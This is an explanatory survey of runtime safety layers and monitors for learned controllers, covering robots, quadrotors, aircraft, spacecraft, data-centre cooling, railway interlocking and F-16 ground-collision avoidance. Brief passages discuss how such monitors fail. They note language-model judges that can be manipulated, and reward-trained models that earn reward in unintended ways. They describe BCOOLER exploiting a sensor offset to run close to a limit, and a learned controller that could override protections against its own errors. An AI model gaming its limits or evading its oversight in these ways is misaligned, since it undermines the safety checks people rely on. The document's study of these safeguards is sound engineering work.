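VIRF's perception test does not settle what a checker should do with a label that is probably right but not certain. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) proposes an architecture in which every fact from a camera keeps a confidence score. The paper works through an example in which a robot fastens a screw but reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well the architecture performs.

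In the example, a vision-language model identifies a screw with 93% confidence and its thread size, M3, with 70%. The size and material of the hole come from the factory's design records, which the system treats as certain. The planner then queries the knowledge base and finds that the screw fits the hole, that it needs a Phillips screwdriver, and that the material can take 0.6 newton metres of torque. The planner writes a five-step plan, and the system checks each action against the constraints before passing it to the controller.

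Wickramarachchi and colleagues say the planner can hold back facts with low confidence, but they don't set a threshold. In their example, the planner answers that the screw fits, without qualification, although this depends on a thread size that the camera software identified with only 70% confidence. A threshold of 80% would stop the robot and perhaps have someone measure the screw. A threshold of 60% would let it continue, and if the label was wrong, the compatibility rule would approve the wrong screw.

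The robot could still detect the error during tightening. The proposal limits how quickly the torque may rise as the screw turns, because a sudden rise can mean that the threads have crossed. If the torque rose too quickly, the robot would reverse, realign the screw and try again, or call for help. This check uses a force sensor in the wrist, so it could catch some camera errors that had passed the logic check.

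## Experiments comparing constraint layers with other safeguards

When VIRF rejects a plan, the robot can stand still while the planner writes another, but a quadrotor in flight needs a safe command immediately. Krasowski and colleagues used a quadrotor to test replacement, masking and projection, their term for adjusting an action to the nearest safe one.

### Three interventions on a simulated quadrotor

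The main task was to keep a simulated quadrotor hovering at a fixed point while random disturbances of limited size pushed it. Krasowski and colleagues calculated one safe invariant set in advance and used it for every method, so that differences in the results would come from the intervention and not from the safety check. They tested each method with five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times. They also ran a simpler task with an inverted pendulum.

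The system stayed within its limits during and after training under all three interventions. The simulator drew its disturbances from the same bounded set that the safety calculation assumed, so this result confirms that the software did what the proof required. The experiment didn't test wind stronger than the assumed maximum.

The table gives the average reward of the trained controllers for three of the five setups, where values closer to zero are better. PPO and TD3 are common learning algorithms. The discrete version of PPO picks from a list of commands, and the continuous version picks any value in a range. The percentages are the share of time steps in which the layer changed the action. Masking has no percentage because it limits the available actions before the model chooses one.

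| Safeguard | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Replacement by a failsafe controller | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Without a layer, continuous PPO and TD3 had violation rates of 94% and 95%, and their rewards were far worse than with any of the interventions. Discrete PPO had no violations in this test even without a layer and earned slightly more reward than the protected versions in the table, so the layer added a guarantee against violations but no measurable benefit.

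Replacement ranks first when results are averaged over all five algorithms. Random replacement earned an average reward of about −0.18 and changed 8% of actions, while projection earned −0.24 and changed 37%. But the order depends on the algorithm: masking was best with TD3, and a failsafe controller was best with continuous PPO. The differences are also often no larger than the spread between test episodes, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method would work best on any particular machine.

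Projection performed poorly because it moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves the system with fewer safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, very few may remain. Small rounding errors can also leave the optimisation without a solution, so the system still needs a stored plan or a failsafe controller. A random safe action can fall anywhere in the safe set, which also gives the learner more varied experience. Masking was handicapped for continuous commands because the version in the benchmark could represent the safe set only as a box with the same centre as the full range of commands, which can leave out many safe actions.

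### What the learner records after an intervention

The results also depended on how the training data described each intervention. Suppose the learner proposes action A and the layer carries out action B. The training record can credit the learner with A, credit it with B, or credit it with A and subtract a penalty. For discrete PPO with random replacement, the trained controllers behaved as follows:

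| Training record | Reward | Actions replaced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Credits the replacement action | −0.42 | 82% |
| Credits the original proposal | −0.13 | 2% |
| Credits the original proposal, with a penalty | −0.11 | 0% |

PPO assumes that its training data come from its own current behaviour, which isn't true if the layer's actions are recorded as its own. None of the three controllers had any violations. In the first case, however, the layer was flying the quadrotor most of the time, which a count of violations alone would not have shown.

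No method was consistently best in the other experiments in the same survey. In a study of energy management by Ceusters and colleagues, a failsafe controller did better than random replacement, whereas random replacement did better with most algorithms in the quadrotor experiment. Brosowsky and colleagues found that models learned a driving task slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another driving study, by Wang, the model reached its goal less often with masking than with projection, perhaps because the masked model had only three actions to choose from. An engineer may reasonably choose the more convenient method. As Krasowski and colleagues point out, masking is easy to build for a short list of actions, and projection may suit a team that already has a barrier function.

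### A pendulum and a rover under Simplex

Real machines have delays, worn parts and sensor noise that a simulator may leave out. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) put neural-network controllers on two real machines, both of which used the Simplex architecture.

Each machine had one computer divided into two isolated parts. One part ran the neural network on ordinary Linux. The other read the safety-critical sensors, ran the monitor and the backup, and drove the motors. Every command from the network had to pass through the second part, so a software fault or an intruder in the first part could not reach the motors directly.

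The first machine balances a rod at the end of a rotating arm. To measure how close it is to falling, Nesti and colleagues calculate

```
index = xᵀPx
```

where x contains the two angles and their speeds, measured from the balanced position, and P is a matrix of fixed weights. The index is 0 when the rod is balanced. States with an index below 1 form an ellipsoid inside the estimated region from which the backup can recover. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and, as a latched system, returns control only when it falls below 0.1.

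The researchers tested the system by giving the rod a strong push. The network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the backup, which restored the balance before the network took over again. The monitor's part of the computer is due to receive a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.976 milliseconds, just within that limit.

The monitor checks the current state but doesn't predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing stability would require prediction, because one bad command could carry the rod past the point of recovery between two checks. They omitted prediction because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate, and they never observed this failure. The storage tank rule that used only the present level had the same gap. The pendulum experiment therefore showed that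 a plausible threshold worked in testing, but it lacks the proof of stability that the Simplex architecture can provide.

The second machine, a wheeled rover, drove along a corridor about 20 metres long with two bends. A lidar used laser light to measure the distances ahead and to either side. The backup used three zones around the rover. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone, and in the inner zone it stopped the rover until a person approved a restart.

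| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Constant command of nearly 3 m/s towards a wall or obstacle | The zones slowed the rover and it stopped without a collision |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | The stop command came within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle |
| Simulated attack that doubled the network's speed output | The rover weaved, the zones limited its speed, and it finished without a stop or a collision |

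In normal driving the speed limits had no effect, because the network could not output more than 1 m/s. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, and larger side zones would have caused many unnecessary stops, so Nesti and colleagues kept the zones small and argued that the network's low speed made this safe. But the architecture is supposed to treat the network as untrustworthy, and the simulated attack removed the network's 1 m/s cap. The rover still got through, which is reassuring about this corridor but doesn't show that the side zones are safe at full speed.

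The researchers recorded no false stops and no missed obstacles. But they don't report how often they repeated the tests, and they didn't compare the results with runs that had no monitor. They also left sensor faults for separate work, so a lidar that reported a nearby wall as distant would defeat the zones. Three of the seven authors own shares in the company that makes the software separating the two parts of the computer.

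### A taxiing aircraft with badly trained vision

The faults in those tests came from outside the networks, but a demonstration by the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace used a defect in the learned component itself. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design. A neural network estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the control system uses that estimate to steer. The engineers wanted the aircraft to stay on the pavement without stopping unnecessarily.

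Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance by other means. One adds up velocity readings from GPS, one detects the painted line with ordinary image processing, and one adds up accelerations from an inertial sensor. The system continually selects the estimate with the highest confidence, predicts where the aircraft would come to a stop, and issues a normal, slow or halt command. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance. It also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reach higher confidence, so the aircraft may not have to stop.

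The engineers created the defect by training the network on too narrow a set of images. One version was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. He does not report the number of runs or the rate of unnecessary stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work, but not how reliably.

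The monitor checked the aircraft's position, so it could respond to a steering error whatever the cause, without a specific rule about morning light. A rule about outcomes is therefore less likely to have gaps than a list of known faults, provided that sensors can measure the outcome. The image-processing monitor isn't fully separate from the network because it also needs a camera, so glare could affect both. The system also uses that monitor's estimate to correct the GPS position. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for measuring an aircraft's distance from a painted line, but it may be harder for judging whether a load is fragile.

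### The cost of taking over too early

A monitor can prevent every accident and still keep the machine from doing its job if it intervenes whenever the learned controller is briefly off course. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) examines this problem in a learned controller for spacecraft guidance, navigation and control. It found that a latching shield, which switches to a safe holding mode and stays there, can suppress even a capable controller by taking over after errors the controller might have corrected itself.

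The proposed remedy gives the learned controller a deadline to recover, and the shield takes over only if the controller misses it. In the reported test, the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous and the shield still caught failures to recover. That figure measures the controller's share of control, not the probability of safety.

The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a limit from past results. A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose engineers record 99 successful recoveries and want a deadline that no more than 5% of future recoveries will exceed. They sort the times from shortest to longest and use the one in position

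```
(99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95
```

If the 95th time is 40 seconds, the shield waits 40 seconds. The method doesn't need a model of the spacecraft, and the recovery times can follow any distribution, but it assumes that future recoveries come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. A damaged thruster could slow every recovery and invalidate the 5% figure. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with a method for data whose distribution is unknown and may change over time.

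Waiting until a deadline for the controller to recover also adds risk, because if it doesn't recover, the system can end up further from safety. The backup must therefore still be able to make the system safe when the deadline passes, and the percentage of successful recoveries doesn't measure whether it can.

Backup controllers face a similar trade-off. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) designed backups that had to return an inverted pendulum to safety within a fixed time. With a limit of 2.5 seconds, the method produced working controllers for eight sampling periods, from 20 to 240 milliseconds. With a limit of 2 seconds, it produced them for only three, the longest of which was 60 milliseconds. The controllers for a 1-second limit worked from so few states that they were unusable. A backup that must recover very quickly has to take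 over while the system is still close to normal, so requiring faster recovery can cause earlier interventions.

Another way to avoid early intervention is to calculate how long a switch can safely wait. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) defines a tube of states around a planned path and proves that a recovery controller can bring a robot back from anywhere inside it. If L is the robot's distance from the path, the argument amounts to

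```
dL/dt ≤ −γL + d
```

Here γ is the rate at which the controller reduces the distance, and d is the most that disturbances can add per second. The robot can't leave a tube of radius r around the path as long as d ≤ γr. With invented values of r = 2 m, γ = 0.5 per second and d = 0.4 m/s, recovery reduces the distance by 1 m/s at the tube's edge while disturbances add at most 0.4 m/s. The robot eventually settles within d/γ = 0.8 m of the path. A disturbance above 1 m/s would remove the guarantee that it stays in the tube. The method then searches for the best time to switch, and any solution it finds is certified as safe.

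### Penalties during training

Engineers can subtract reward for unsafe actions during training instead of blocking them, so that the learner comes to avoid them. This requires a signal that something unsafe has happened, but no model of the machine. Krasowski and colleagues consider it promising where unsafe actions do little damage, since the learner must take some before it can learn to avoid them.

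Even a well-trained model isn't guaranteed to be safe. The penalty may omit a hazard, or the model may earn reward in a way its designers didn't intend. It may also behave unpredictably in situations that training didn't cover. A penalty may also lead the model to avoid danger by ignoring its task.

The quadrotor benchmark shows that adding a penalty to a constraint layer can help. With discrete PPO and a failsafe controller, penalizing each intervention reduced the share of replaced actions from 41% to 1% and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.19. With TD3 and random replacement, the penalty made almost no difference. None of the controllers without a layer had a safety penalty, so the benchmark doesn't directly compare a penalty with a layer. The results support training the model so that the layer intervenes less often, but not removing the layer afterwards.

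### Learned safety critics

A safety critic is a model trained to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. It can block actions above a chosen level of risk or trigger a backup. It needs examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour, which engineers may have to collect in simulation. According to Krasowski and colleagues, such probabilistic methods are especially suitable when nobody can set firm bounds on measurement errors, modelling errors and disturbances. However, they sometimes fail to detect an unsafe action.

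In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus and colleagues (2020) trained a model to decide when a backup should take over. In their experiments, it consistently outperformed a rule designed by engineers. This is an argument against fixed thresholds, which people often set by trial and error, as Nesti and colleagues did for the rover's speed limits. However, better average performance doesn't limit how badly the learned model may behave in situations that weren't in its training.

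Engineers can combine the two approaches. Black-box Simplex, for example, uses a fixed check to test a learned component's recovery plan. Nesti and colleagues mention neural networks that estimate the region from which a backup can recover, but advise certifying such a network before using it in a monitor.

### Confidence thresholds

Many learned models give a confidence score with each answer, and a simple safeguard is to act only on answers that score above a threshold, such as 80%. This safeguard needs no list of hazards, but it works only if scores are lower when the model is wrong. Nesti and colleagues note that small malicious changes to an image can make a model give a wrong answer with very high confidence.

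Even with an accurate score of 80%, an engineer can't tell whether the remaining error is dangerous. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) instead bases the threshold on how much perception error the controller can tolerate. The controller always keeps a fallback plan that doesn't depend on the perception model. When a monitor calibrated with conformal prediction detects that the error has exceeded the tolerated level, the system switches to the fallback. This gives the whole system a statistical safety guarantee, which an arbitrary threshold can't.

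The taxiing system relies less on confidence. Its fourth monitor checks whether the current camera image resembles the training data, and the system uses the result to decide when it may recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. The position monitors trigger the slowdown or halt, so a falsely high confidence score can't by itself keep a straying aircraft moving at normal speed.

### Language models as judges

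A language model that approves or rejects plans needs a written description or an image of the situation. It may recognise a danger that no engineer listed, but it offers no guarantee and can hallucinate or be manipulated.

A judge may also miss the same hazards as the planner. Suppose a planner produces 20 unsafe plans and a judge misses 10% of unsafe plans. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the judge misses about 2. But suppose 8 of the 20 result from an error that both models make, such as classifying a certain metal-rimmed cup as microwave-safe. The judge then misses all 8, plus about 1 of the other 12. Testing the judge on plans written by people wouldn't reveal this problem, because those plans wouldn't contain the planner's typical mistakes.

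VIRF's kitchen experiment provides only indirect evidence. Rules in the planner's own prompt prevented most hazardous plans, which shows that a language model can apply written safety rules fairly well. A separate judge might do better or might repeat the planner's errors.

### Human approval

A person can notice things that no sensor records, but only if they can see evidence other than the system's own records. The operator in Water UK's example could look at the container itself. An operator who approved deliveries from a screen would see "hypochlorite" on the paperwork and agree. For tank 7, having a person sign off after seeing the same incorrect register adds no new information.

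People are also too slow for many machines. Nobody can approve a pendulum command every 4 milliseconds, or react reliably to a thrown box within a tenth of a second. An operator had to approve the rover's restart after it had stopped, which is a more suitable point for human judgement. Nesti and colleagues didn't test whether operators made that decision correctly. VIRF's noise test likewise didn't show whether users would answer VIRF's questions correctly.

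Frequent false blocks weaken human approval as a safeguard, because an operator who has found most recent blocks to be wrong may start overriding them without looking. Approval is therefore most useful for rare decisions that can wait, and when the operator must inspect something physical before approving.

### Fixed rules and learned checks together

The case for fixed layers is that people can read the rules, prove what follows from them and test them separately from the learned model. The quadrotor benchmark shows that this separation is useful in practice, since the same safety calculation protected controllers trained by five different algorithms. Kim and colleagues similarly argue for building a robot's guardrails as separate modules around its learned model.

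The argument for learned checks starts with the gaps in fixed rules. A speed limit can't identify a dangerous handover, and VIRF's 92 axioms from documents prevented almost none of its planner's mistakes. Supporters of fixed rules can correctly reply that learned checks also have gaps, which nobody can list, but a person standing next to a robot is still at risk if its rules omit the relevant hazard.

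The two positions conflict only if a system can have only one safeguard. If a learned check can add vetoes but can't cancel the fixed layer's vetoes, the fixed layer's proof still holds as long as the fallback is safe. The learned check can still cause false blocks, so it is worth adding only if it catches hazards that the rules miss. The experiments above don't measure that benefit, because none tested a fixed layer with and without a learned check on the same unlisted hazards.

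| Safeguard | Information it needs | Guarantee | Typical failure | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed constraint layer | Rules or a model of the machine, and an accurate state estimate | Safety within the written limits while the assumptions hold | Missing rule, wrong reading, or too many false blocks | No violations with any of three interventions on a simulated quadrotor |
| Penalty during training | A signal for unsafe behaviour, and experience of it | None | Omitted hazard, or conditions unlike training | Added to a failsafe layer, reduced replaced actions from 41% to 1% with one algorithm |
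| Learned safety critic | Examples of safe and unsafe behaviour | At most a probability | Undetected hazard in unfamiliar conditions | A learned switch outperformed an engineered rule in a 2020 study |
| Confidence threshold | Scores that reflect real errors, and calibration data | A statistical error rate, if calibrated and conditions stay similar | Confident mistake | Calibrated monitor with a fallback that doesn't rely on perception (2023) |
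| Language model as judge | A description or image of the plan and situation | None | Hallucination, manipulation, or the planner's own error | Indirect: rules in the planner's prompt reduced hazardous plans from 11.9% to 0.9% |
| Human approval | Time, and evidence independent of the system's records | None | Routine approval, or reliance on the same wrong record | Indirect: the rover waited for an operator after a stop, but the study didn't measure operators' accuracy |

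## Constraint layers in operating plants and vehicles

The monitors on the rover and the taxiing aircraft were used only in tests. Google has let a learned controller run the cooling in several of its data centres, which need cooling all year, within limits that its operators wrote. Constraint layers have a longer record in railway signalling and fighter aircraft, where they overrule ordinary software or a human pilot rather than a learned controller.

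### Google's cooling system, from advice to control

In 2016, Google tested software that recommended settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers that remove heat from its servers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, and the software used these predictions to check whether a recommendation would take the data centre past its operating limits. Operators then vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

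Trained networks decided whether an action would break a limit, so this check wasn't a constraint layer. The operators were the only check that didn't depend on the networks.

Evans and Gao report that the system used 40% less energy for cooling in a live data centre. Their graph shows one typical day, on which the recommendations were switched on and then off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) repeats the criticism that the 40% claim was neither peer reviewed nor reproducible.

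The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so Google automated the process. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how possible combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
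3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence, checks the rest against a list of constraints defined by the operators, and picks the one that should use the least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen action against a second set of constraints before carrying it out.

The fourth step is a constraint layer in the full sense. It runs on a separate system at the site, so it can stop a bad command even if the cloud software has a bug or the command changes on the way. It protects less against a wrong reading if the cloud and on-site checks use the same sensor.

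Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, most of which deal with what happens after an action has passed:

| Mechanism | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the model has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again at the site |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the equipment |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety constraints |
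| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the cooling if the learned controller is switched off |
| Human override | Lets an operator take over at any time |

The fallback was the kind of conventional automation that already ran such plants. It has to be ready all the time because a data centre can't stop cooling while someone works out what went wrong. A smooth transfer to it also matters, because a sudden change in pumps or chillers could disturb the cooling.

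The plant's energy efficiency, measured as the energy needed for each unit of cooling, was 12% better at launch and about 30% better after nine months than before the learned controller took over. The published figure is a trailing twelve-month average, which evens out the seasons but can't separate the controller's effect from other changes to the plant.

Google kept the controller within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. The company planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but the published record covers only the narrow range.

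Neither announcement gives the limits, the number of actions the local system rejected, or the number of failovers. Gamble and Gao describe the system as operating "safely and dependably", but a reader can't tell whether the fixed checks blocked dangerous actions or none were ever recommended.

### Two commercial buildings

A later trial used a similar algorithm at two sites and revealed much more about the constraints. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran it with Trane, a supplier of building controls, and reported it in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Their learned controller, BCOOLER, ran the plants that chill water for a university campus and for a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps to run.

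There were 59 constraints on these settings. A typical one would be that a chiller's target temperature must not exceed 42 °F, which ordinary code can check with certainty before sending the command. The other 24 constraints concerned later sensor readings, such as a water temperature that must stay below 45 °F for the next 15 minutes. To check those, ten neural networks predicted the reading, and the controller kept an action only if

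```
average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit
```

With a limit of 45 °F, an average prediction of 44.4 °F passes if the standard deviation is 0.4 °F but fails if it is 0.8 °F. Including the standard deviation makes the check stricter when the networks disagree. But all ten networks learned from the same data, so they can agree on a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues guaranteed only the constraints on settings and accepted small violations of the others.

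Each command then went to the building management system, which had its own safety checks and could change the command before passing it to the equipment. The default controller was a set of hand-written rules called the sequence of operations. BCOOLER gained control only after an operator flipped a switch, and control returned to the rules automatically if a constraint was violated by more than the tolerated amount or if BCOOLER failed to produce an action. Google or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, after which Trane had to flip the switch again to restart it.

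Over three months at each site, BCOOLER and the hand-written rules ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each change of controller and compared hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the hand-written rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Alternating the controllers gives stronger evidence than comparing BCOOLER with past performance. Engineers had also tuned the hand-written rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat.

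The trial compared BCOOLER and its constraints with the old controller. It never ran BCOOLER without the constraints, so it can't show how much they increased energy use or how many hazards they prevented.

### Constraints that were too tight, and sensors that disagreed

Writing the 83 constraints was difficult because the facility managers had never had to list every rule in mathematical form, although they could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable. Some rules depended on several measurements and on values that a manager might change. For example, one temperature had to stay below a limit that the system recalculated from a sloping line between two other pairs of values.

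Some combinations of constraints left no permitted action. The engineers noticed this when BCOOLER returned nothing, then traced the conflicting rules and corrected them with Trane. They found other wrongly blocked actions by comparing BCOOLER with the old controller, which had sometimes taken actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if the constraints had allowed them. Other limits were so tight that both controllers violated them.

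An established controller's past actions are useful for testing whether a constraint layer blocks safe actions. If the controller has taken an action many times without trouble and the layer would refuse it, the constraint is probably too tight. Past actions are much less useful for finding missed hazards. The old rules repeated many of the same settings, while BCOOLER deliberately explored new ones, and a missing constraint may matter only at those new settings.

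Engineers used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers and left the other settings to the networks. The plant could not turn a chiller on and off more than once in two hours, so before turning one off, the controller needed a forecast showing that the remaining chillers could meet the cooling demand for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The storage tank with the slow valve had the same problem on a smaller scale.

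Luo and colleagues also found problems with the sensors, including missing data, implausible values, sudden jumps and readings stuck on one value. Some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints. For example, if a rule correctly limits water to 45 °F but an accurate sensor reports in Celsius, water at 12 °C (about 54 °F) gives a reading of 12 and passes the check even though it is too warm.

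When data was missing briefly, the system used the last reading if it fell within a set period. This keeps the plant running when one message is lost, but it means treating the missing value as unchanged. Software checks caught many of the data problems automatically. The team found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or after it had lost control of the plant.

In one example, a chiller's own temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still have the main sensor read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one if the main sensor is accurate. But if the main sensor reads 2 °F too low, the water is really at 47 °F and the limit only appears to be met. A controller that saves energy by running close to a limit will tend to exploit any error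 that makes the limit look further away.

### Learned cooling control in 2026

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, published in March 2026, describes the trial by Luo and colleagues as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Most research hasn't gone that far. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) classified 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 used only simulation, while five reached physical hardware or a production facility. One person did the classification from abstracts, so the exact numbers are uncertain. According to the same overview, two representative studies of safe learning for cooling provide explicit safety guarantees, but it credits neither with validation beyond simulation.

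Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, likewise describe reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as being at an early stage. They cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. Their system tests a proposed control policy on a digital twin, a continuously updated simulation of the plant, before an expert verifies it. On a real cooling system, it cut energy use by up to 4.09% without breaching service agreements. The twin combines physical equations with models trained on data, so it's only partly a fixed check. An error in the trained models could make a dangerous policy look safe to the expert too.

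Companies are nevertheless using learned control in production. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites energy savings of 14–21% in one production data centre. Phaidra (2026), which sells such controllers, announced that its software adjusts liquid cooling as soon as the computers' power draw changes, without waiting for the coolant to warm up. In tests on working systems, the software reduced temperature overshoots by 75–80% compared with well-tuned conventional control. These are the vendor's own figures, and they measure temperature control, not how often the software was overruled. Phaidra and the cloud company CoreWeave are extending the software across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet.

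Other operators give the software no control. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, reports that Aligned Data Centers is installing another Phaidra product, which reads data from the cooling and power systems and advises staff. Read-only access limits what a faulty model can do directly, but staff can still follow bad advice, as they could with Google's system in 2016.

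### ELEKTRA, a railway interlocking with two channels

A railway interlocking prevents trains from receiving conflicting routes. It keeps a signal at stop unless the route beyond it is clear and safe. It makes these decisions using a control table with a row for each route and a column for each relevant trackside device, according to Bellini, Nesi and Zaza, who built a prototype ontology for checking station layouts.

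Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic interlocking called ELEKTRA in 1985. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) reports that the first one entered service in 1989 and that about 15 were running by 1995. Thales' *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* product information later described the system as having two different software channels and a rating of SIL 4, the highest safety level. An installation at the Wels marshalling yard controlled 188 sets of points, according to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002).

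Kantz and Koza distinguish ELEKTRA's protection for safety from its protection for reliability. For safety, it has two channels with different designs, so a mistake in one is less likely to exist in the other. For reliability, it uses triplicated hardware and can recover a failed unit while the system keeps running. Three copies of the same program would protect against a broken computer but not against a programming error, because all three would make the same mistake.

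A second channel works as a constraint layer if the first can't move points or clear a signal unless the second permits it. If an error in the main program would let two trains take crossing routes, a safety channel with its own rules could block the second route and keep the signal at stop. A train can usually wait at a red signal, so simply blocking a command is a much better fallback here than it would be for a quadrotor.

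ELEKTRA's main channel was ordinary software, so its record supports only part of the case for putting a fixed layer around a learned model. The principle of separate designs still applies, and so does its main weakness. If both channels register an occupied track as empty, they can still approve a train movement that causes a collision, even though their rules differ.

The reliability figures do not carry over, because a learned model may make unsafe proposals far more often. If the two components' errors are independent, the rate of missed hazards is

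```
rate of unsafe proposals × share that the safety channel misses
```

Suppose a hypothetical safety channel misses 1% of unsafe proposals. If a conventional main channel makes one unsafe proposal in 10 million, then one proposal in a billion is both unsafe and approved. If a learned model makes one in 1,000, that rate rises to one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as high. The real difference could be larger, because a model trained to get trains through a junction quickly may keep proposing whatever the rules fail to forbid, and the safety channel would then miss more than 1%.

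### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The US Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014.

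When Auto GCAS detects an imminent crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but Defence Blog notes that there is an override. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a case in which a trainee from an allied air force lost consciousness under high acceleration and the system flew the aircraft away from the ground.

Air Combat Command's published requirements include preventing ground collisions and activating only when necessary to prevent one. The second requirement matters because fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and an unnecessary pull-up could spoil an attack or lead pilots to distrust the system. The system therefore waits until any further delay would leave too little room for the fallback manoeuvre. In an early save, during a steep attack on a ground target, it activated "at the very last possible second",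 its programme manager told Air Force Magazine.

A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose an aircraft dives at 45° and 200 m/s, needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright, and then pulls up along a circle with a radius of 1,000 m. The height it needs is

```
roll:     200 × sin 45° × 1.5     ≈ 212 m
pull-up:  1,000 × (1 − cos 45°)   ≈ 293 m
total                             ≈ 505 m
```

A system that acts at 505 m leaves no margin. Acting one second earlier raises the threshold to about 646 m, but would interrupt a pilot who planned to start the same recovery at 600 m. As with the Simplex architecture, the switching point depends on what the fallback can still achieve, and on knowing the aircraft's height, speed and attitude and the height of the ground ahead.

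The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest official count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. An earlier count by the laboratory was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. The system remains in use, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows a technician servicing its components in March 2026.

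The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 accidents of this type. The saves alone can't establish that rate, because even 11 successes in 11 independent emergencies would exclude, with 95% confidence, only success rates below about 76%. They do show that a fixed system can recover a real aircraft when its pilot can't.

Auto GCAS responds to the aircraft's path, so in principle it could also protect an aircraft flown by a neural network. But the system deals with rare lapses by trained pilots, who otherwise try to stay clear of the ground. A learned controller might fly close to the activation threshold all the time, where small errors in height or terrain data would matter much more. The override would also need rethinking. Letting a pilot who can see the ground overrule the system makes sense, but a learned controller with the same power could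 cancel the protection against its own mistakes.

### What operating records leave out

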